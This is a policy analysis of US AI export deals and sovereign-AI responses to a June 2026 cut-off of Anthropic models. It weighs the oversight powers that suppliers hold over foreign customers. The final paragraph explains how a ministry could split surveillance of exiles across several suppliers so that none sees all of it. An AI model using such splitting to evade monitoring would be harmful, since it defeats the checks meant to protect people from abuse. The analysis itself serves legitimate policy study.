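Chavez would vary the conditions by partner, using four tests: how closely the country's interests match America's, what it wants the AI for, whether its institutions can enforce safeguards, and how large the project is. Close allies would get access by default if they met basic conditions, including a promise of civilian use. Countries with weak institutions would have to accept direct contractual control, monitoring while the systems run, and less access to the strongest models. If these measures couldn't reduce the main risks, the United States would refuse.

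IFP's conditions would help keep chips and computing power away from unauthorised users. Only Chavez's second test directly addresses the ministry's surveillance of exiles, because he names mass surveillance as a use that may be unacceptable. The test would be hard to apply, because a government that planned to monitor exiles would be unlikely to say so in its application, and officials would need some way to notice a later change of use.

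The government also has limited power to make companies accept conditions. IFP calculates that the two likely federal lenders have about $305 billion to lend over six years, for energy and transport projects as well as AI. It expects the big American cloud companies to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone. A company that can finance its own data centre may decide that federal help isn't worth the extra rules. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warns against using the program to approve deals that the industry would pursue anyway. IFP would likewise spend the money in contested markets such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia rather than in the Gulf, where American companies are already well established.

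Commerce promised to consider proposals as they came in, but by early December 2026 it didn't seem to have publicly named an approved package. It was still building up the organisation behind the program. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) announces a new centre that will be the main gateway for these exports. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI.)

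### Paying for chips with investment

In March 2026 the administration was considering a general rule that would have made the size of an order decisive. Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs* describes three steps:

| Size of order, in GB300s or their equivalent | Reported requirement |
|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | Simplified process |
| 1,000 to 200,000 | Advance approval, a licence and some openness about operations |
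| 200,000 or more | Investment in American AI data centres, possible inspections and perhaps security assurances |

The idea came from the UAE deal, in which the country agreed to invest a dollar in American infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own. Tom's Hardware says this effectively doubled the price of the hardware, but that overstates the cost, because the UAE owns what it invests in and may earn a good return.

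A foreign government's investment of billions of dollars in American data centres might deter misuse, since Washington could freeze it. But the investment doesn't help anyone see what happens in a data centre abroad, and it gives American companies a reason to keep their investor happy. Chavez raises the possibility that these companies will go easier on human rights to protect their funding, and that Gulf capital will influence American export decisions.

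The proposal doesn't seem to have become law. When BIS replaced the Diffusion Rule in November, it chose licences for particular countries and limits on remote access. The summaries by Katten, Holland & Knight and Morrison Foerster mention neither the 200,000-chip step nor compulsory investment. Washington can still ask for investment when it negotiates with a single country, as it did with the UAE.

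### Are the deals a good bargain?

Supporters of the deals argue that Gulf states will build large data centres anyway, so it is better that they use American technology. Egan (2025) argues in *Global Compute and National Security* that whichever country supplies the world's computing power will have the most influence over the rules for its use, and can crowd out China. G42's break with Huawei is good evidence for the claim about China, because the company gave something up and did so before most of the chips arrived. In May 2026, the UAE's ambassador said that his country had chosen American technology and was "not hedging".

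The value of this depends on what the Gulf states could have bought instead. Chinese chipmakers couldn't meet demand at home in 2026, so they could not have equipped a campus of this size abroad. The threat will become more serious if Chinese production catches up, but by then a country with American data centres, software and trained engineers will find it expensive to switch.

American companies also benefit directly. Chavez estimates that Stargate's first phase could cost about $14.4 billion, and much of that should go on American chips. The Gulf can also supply electricity quickly. In the United States, projects totalling about 2,300 gigawatts are waiting to connect to the grid, according to The National, whereas state-backed companies in the UAE plan the power stations and much of the demand together.

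The usual objection is that China will get to use the chips. Egan told The Cipher Brief that inspections and location checks could manage smuggling fairly well, and that she was more worried about Chinese users renting capacity through shell companies. Adamson had visited one of the UAE's data centres and found the security robust in many ways, with Chinese nationals barred from many such sites. But physical security can't stop a customer who logs in from elsewhere, so the checks on customers matter more.

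A second concern is the amount of computing power abroad, even if China never gains access to it. Egan would keep the training of the most advanced models in the United States and its closest allies, and offer other partners less powerful facilities. She fears that states with ample money and energy and few legal obstacles to building could otherwise overtake the United States. American operators would reduce this risk because they could decide which training runs to accept on their share of the chips, but G42 and Humain will make that decision for their own share.

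The deals offer the least protection against repression by the partner itself, because the known safeguards are mostly about China. Adamson noted that both countries are undemocratic and have a history of surveillance and human rights abuses. If a UAE ministry used G42's chips to search exiles' letters, it could still comply with a ban on Chinese equipment, staff and customers. Logs might reveal the search if they recorded what the ministry was doing, but this would help only if someone had the right to object.

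Washington might also be reluctant to object. According to Freifeld, the reasons Commerce gave for relaxing the rules for the UAE in July 2026 included the country's help against Iran, its trade with the United States and its more than $1 trillion in investments there. A government that grants access for those reasons is unlikely to withdraw it over the treatment of a few exiles. The July change also let the UAE government obtain chips without a licence, so a ministry there may not need G42 or an American cloud company.

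## Why do some partners refuse to depend on leased AI?

A ministry with no plans to spy on anyone may still insist on owning its chips, because every power that lets a supplier oversee a lease also lets the supplier, or its government, do something the customer may dislike. A supplier that can identify users can exclude a whole country's citizens. If it can monitor use, it can read state secrets or pass them to its own government. If it can refuse requests, it can change what it considers acceptable after both sides have signed, and if it can end access, it can do so during an unrelated dispute.

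Customers of Anthropic's strongest models ran into most of these problems within a month, through steps that required no foreign customer's consent. On June 9, 2026, the company stopped offering to keep no records of their requests. On June 12, it switched the models off because of a US government order. On June 30, when the government withdrew the order, Anthropic said it would notify the government of significant patterns of misuse.

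Some American advocates of leasing see partners' dependence as an advantage. IFP recommends cloud services partly for their "stickiness", since customers who rent chips, software and applications together keep paying and leave little room for a Chinese competitor. But IFP also warns that countries that fear being cut off may buy American AI and keep it out of their critical operations. The supplier would then have little to oversee and little leverage.

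### What governments did after June

Many governments objected to the June cut-off, but few announced new spending in response, and some of the programmes in the headlines predated it.

South Korea made the clearest new decision to build its own AI. On July 16, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said the country would train an existing Korean model on security data and launch it as a cybersecurity model by the end of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to launch sovereign AI for cybersecurity this year* (2026). Fears over access to foreign models had sped up the work, according to Park's *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (2026). Bae acknowledged that Korea's current AI wasn't good enough to counter AI-assisted attacks, and said the country should consider building a model as capable as Mythos in the long run.

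However, Korea's broader contest to develop a national model began in 2025, and only four companies were left in it by mid-June 2026, according to Business Standard's *Restrictions on Anthropic underscore need for sovereign AI*. At the end of August, the country's new AI policy chief, Ha Jung-woo, warned that US controls could return at any time. He also wanted to review whether the national project could still narrow the gap with frontier models (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*).

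The British government under Keir Starmer first lobbied the White House for an exemption, over the weekend after the order. Stan's *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (2026) reports that a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption. In August, the Financial Times reported that the government had ordered an urgent assessment of how losing access to new Anthropic and OpenAI models would affect the economy and cybersecurity. Fakti.bg's *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access*, which relays that report, also mentions £1.1 billion for computing equipment and a £500 million sovereign AI fund, but doesn't say that either was a response to the cut-off.

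In India, a senior official promised to raise the matter through diplomatic channels, according to *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI* (Das and Aryan, 2026). The government also began work on a strategy for AI infrastructure under domestic control, Kumar reports in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*. Business Today's *India accelerates AI development by backing 12 AI projects* presents government support for twelve projects as a reaction to the cut-off. But the money comes from the IndiaAI Mission, which had produced four models earlier in the year, and officials were already seeking a much larger budget for its second phase.

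Japan learned that a promise of access from one US department offers little assurance when another department controls the licences. In May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Japan's government and financial institutions would get Anthropic's Mythos within two weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Japan government to get access to Anthropic’s latest AI*. In June, the Commerce Department barred all foreigners from its successor, Mythos 5. In July, Japan announced that it was working with allies and developing countries to reduce its dependence on American and Chinese AI. *日本力推「AI主權」策略 降低美中技術依賴風險* (吳, 2026) reports this plan but doesn't connect it to the June order.

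The European Commission said it was assessing the practical effects and that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*. News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026) reports that the Commission's digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, called Europe an economic opportunity and not a security risk. Neither statement announced any spending.

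Companies disagreed about the damage. Neehar Pathare, head of the Indian security firm 63SATS Cybertech, told Das and Aryan that without the models Indian companies would take weeks instead of hours to fix flaws. Pankit Desai, of another security firm, Sequretek, thought losing Fable 5 would hardly matter but losing Mythos 5 was a setback. Desai's view of Fable is more plausible, since the model had been public for only three days and few companies could have come to rely on it. Pathare was describing systems that banks were still designing, and a cut-off after three years of use would do far more harm.

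### Build or bargain?

European researchers agreed that the cut-off was a warning but disagreed on how to respond. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute said Europe couldn't compete with models like Mythos. He proposed securing access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible threats over trade.

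India's spending supports Röttger's doubts about building. The allocations Business Today lists for the country's twelve projects total about 2,194 crore rupees, or roughly a quarter of a billion dollars. A single leading model can cost that much, and nearly half the money goes to one consortium. T.V. Mohandas Pai, a former finance chief of Infosys, called for a fund of 50,000 crore rupees a year, according to The Telegraph India's *AI curbs expose domestic gaps as India Inc seeks stronger sovereign strategy*. Each year's funding would be almost five times the IndiaAI Mission's entire budget.

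Britain's £1.1 billion is also small by frontier standards. It would buy about 17,500 chips at $80,000 each, the price implied by Tencent's Japanese deal. Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands, and in some cases more than a million, according to estimates in Financial Express' *Anthropic curbs revive sovereign AI debate*. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said that Europe also lacks large data centres and enough power stations, and that the French developer Mistral has "fallen far behind", according to The Decoder.

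A country can become less dependent without matching Mythos. A ministry could probably translate embassy mail with a weaker model that it controls. A national cyber defence agency has a harder problem, because attackers may be using the strongest models to look for flaws that its own model can't find. Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy defines digital sovereignty as the ability to keep using critical technology during a political conflict, not as self-sufficiency. By that definition, a government could lease most of its AI and run its own systems for the tasks that must not stop.

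Other governments hope to bargain by supplying something the United States needs. Baroness Lloyd, answering for the British government in the House of Lords, spoke of offering "technologies that no one else can do without", according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*. Herald Business' *AI models now strategic assets like nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that Ha had suggested in July that Korea use its strength in memory chips. The Dong-Ilbo's *Who controls access to AI?* (2026) points to the Netherlands, which takes part in every major negotiation on export controls because only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines.

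This kind of leverage could deter justified cut-offs as well as arbitrary ones. If a ministry used a leased model against exiles and its government could withhold memory chips, Washington would have another reason to ignore the abuse.

### Did customers switch to open or Chinese models?

For most customers in June, the easiest substitute was another American model. Anthropic's older models kept running, and the order didn't affect OpenAI. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) argues that the order therefore did little for American security. It cites a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take an expert about 20 hours. An earlier version of Mythos had succeeded more often, so GPT-5.5 was a weaker but usable substitute.

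During the cut-off, Sakana AI in Tokyo and 360 Security in Beijing launched models that they promoted as alternatives to Mythos and Fable (Constantin, 2026, *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*). Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist of the Indian software company Zoho, wrote, "Why pay money to people who don't even want to sell to you?" He urged organisations to use smaller models, including Chinese open-source ones.

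These anecdotes don't show how many customers moved. Neither do the billion-plus downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models, because the count began long before June and a download doesn't prove that anyone uses the model for serious work. Chinese companies also sell servers with models such as DeepSeek and Qwen preinstalled. According to IFP, Huawei and iFlytek advertise one such product in nearly 70 foreign countries, but customers inside China buy the vast majority of these machines. IFP also says American models still dominate in Europe.

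Services that let customers choose among many developers' models could provide better evidence by comparing Chinese models' share of non-American traffic in May, during the 18-day cut-off, and in the autumn. A lasting rise after Fable 5 returned would suggest that customers had switched because they no longer trusted their access to American models. Any such switch would appear more slowly in government tenders, since a ministry may take a year or more to replace a supplier.

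A customer that switches to a Chinese company's hosted service still depends on a service that can be cut off from abroad. Downloading the weights avoids this problem, but the customer may not get the next version. China's draft licensing rules would let Beijing block future releases, and Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned that nobody should count on companies to keep publishing their weights, according to The Decoder. He thinks Europe needs several developers of its own.

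Moving to downloaded weights weakens oversight more than moving from one American company to another. OpenAI can still check a customer that has left Anthropic and refuse to serve it, but neither company can do this to a ministry that runs Qwen in its own building.

### What it costs to use the threat

A threat to cut off access is strongest when the customer has no good substitute, but carrying out the threat gives the customer a reason to find one.

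1. Suppose a leased model is worth £10 million a day to a country's ministries and hospitals. An 18-day cut-off would cost the country £180 million.
2. The country could keep a weaker model ready for £30 million a year. If this fallback did 60 percent as much good, a cut-off would cost £72 million, a saving of £108 million.
3. The fallback would then be worth having if officials expected such a cut-off at least once every 3.6 years.
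4. If the best available fallback did only 10 percent as much good, it would save just £18 million per cut-off. The country would need to expect a cut-off about every seven months to justify the expense.

In the fourth case, Washington's threat to cut off access is strong and the customer country has little reason to prepare. But weaker models improve, and each actual cut-off leads officials to expect more cut-offs. Once the country has the better fallback, the same threat is worth less than half as much to Washington, and the country keeps the fallback after access returns.

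The reason for a cut-off also affects how customers respond. If Washington suspended one ministry's access for a breach clearly described in its contract, other customers would learn what to avoid. The June order affected foreign customers regardless of what they had done, so they could protect themselves only by depending less on American models.

According to Fakti.bg, Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found it somewhat encouraging that Anthropic couldn't exclude only foreigners from Fable 5 and had to withdraw it from Americans too. A broad cut-off therefore also harms the United States, which gives foreign customers some protection.

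That protection could disappear. Mondaq (2026) reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the cut-off to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. Reliable nationality checks would help a developer keep out banned users and could spare most customers in another emergency. They would also let Washington cut off one country's citizens without disrupting Americans' access, so a partner has some reason to dislike even the most basic oversight power.

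### What a supplier could give up

Partners and analysts have suggested several ways to make leased AI safer for the customer, but most of these weaken at least one of the supplier's oversight powers.

| Remedy | Identify the user | See the use | Refuse a use | End access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice period | Kept | Kept | Kept, if the notice applies only to ending the whole service | Delayed |
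| Guarantee of service | Kept | Kept | Only on agreed grounds | Only on agreed grounds |
| Operation by a local company | Passes to the local operator | Passes to the local operator | Mostly passes to the local operator; the supplier can still train refusals into the model | Delayed or lost |
| Evaluation by the partner | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Joint control of the off switch | Kept | Kept | Kept | Shared |
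| Several suppliers | Kept, for each supplier's own service | Each supplier sees only part | Weaker, because the customer can ask another supplier | Kept, but it hurts the customer less |

The lawyer Fiona Phillips says in SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* that export rules usually set out restrictions in advance, so that companies can plan their contracts around them. The June dispute lasted less than 30 days, so nobody would have lost access if 30 days' notice had been required. But if the bypass had been as dangerous as officials claimed, attackers would have had 30 days to use it. A contract could let the supplier immediately block dangerous kinds of request, such as those for working cyber-attacks, and require notice before it cuts off everything else.

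A customer warned of a cutoff can take less with it from a model lease than from a storage contract. Unit 8200 reportedly moved its files out of Microsoft's data centre in the weeks before Microsoft suspended its service. A ministry with a month's notice can keep the answers it already has from a leased model and collect more, but it can't take the model.

A developer can promise a partner not to suspend service except for listed reasons, but that promise doesn't bind the US government. Anthropic would have had to obey the June order regardless of its contracts. A government could make its own promise in an agreement with the partner, although a later administration might abandon it.

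The supplier could instead keep the power to end access but agree to pay compensation for every day the service is off, even when its government ordered the suspension.

IFP recommends data centres inside the partner's country, and notes that only 33 countries had any public cloud computing for AI in mid-2025. These data centres help customers keep their data under local law. But if an American company runs them, the US government can still order it to stop, even if they use confidential computing. The service can keep running against the US government's wishes only if a local company operates it, as with the Google system that can run for up to a year without contact with Google. The supplier then depends on that company for most of its oversight.

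IFP also proposes "sovereign evaluation" kits that a partner could use to test an American model for security and compliance with local law. Confidential computing would let the partner run these tests on its own premises without access to the weights. The partner could also check that the model it is using is the one it tested, in case the supplier changes the model during the contract.

The supplier gives up the least under this remedy because it keeps all four oversight powers, so it can still cut the partner off. The partner also needs the supplier's permission for each new model. According to Minval Politika, Britain's AI Security Institute was excluded from testing Mythos 5.1 before its release, and British officials feared this might be the start of a trend.

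Suppose the weights sit on a server in the partner's country, and the supplier and the partner share control of a permission that the server needs every week. If both must sign, the supplier can still stop the service, so the partner is no safer than before. If either signature is enough, the partner can keep the service running alone, and the supplier can no longer shut it off.

A third signatory, such as an allied government or an arbitration body, would make joint control more useful. The server would run as long as any two of the three signed. If a ministry were misusing the model, the supplier could stop the server by convincing the third party to join it in refusing to sign. If Washington ordered the supplier to stop signing, the server would still run as long as the other two kept signing.

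Such an arrangement would need Washington's approval in advance, because an American supplier might otherwise break the law by taking part. The server would also have to be outside the United States, since American officials could order a domestic one shut down. The supplier would therefore have to accept the risk of keeping its weights abroad. The third party would also need evidence, which the supplier may not have if the ministry keeps the records.

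One remedy is to use several suppliers, which customers can do without anyone's permission. Computer Weekly reports that the consultancy Gartner advises companies to build software that can work with different developers' models. The Dong-A Ilbo writes that South Korea needs to reduce its dependence on a single country as well as on a single company. Having two American suppliers would have been enough on June 12, but two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the same government's request.

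A ministry with several suppliers can also divide its work so that none of them sees all of it. It might use one supplier's model to translate exiles' letters and another's to list the people who plan to attend a protest. The first supplier would see only translation requests, and could not tell whether the ministry had hired a second supplier in case Washington cut off access or to hide the rest of the work.
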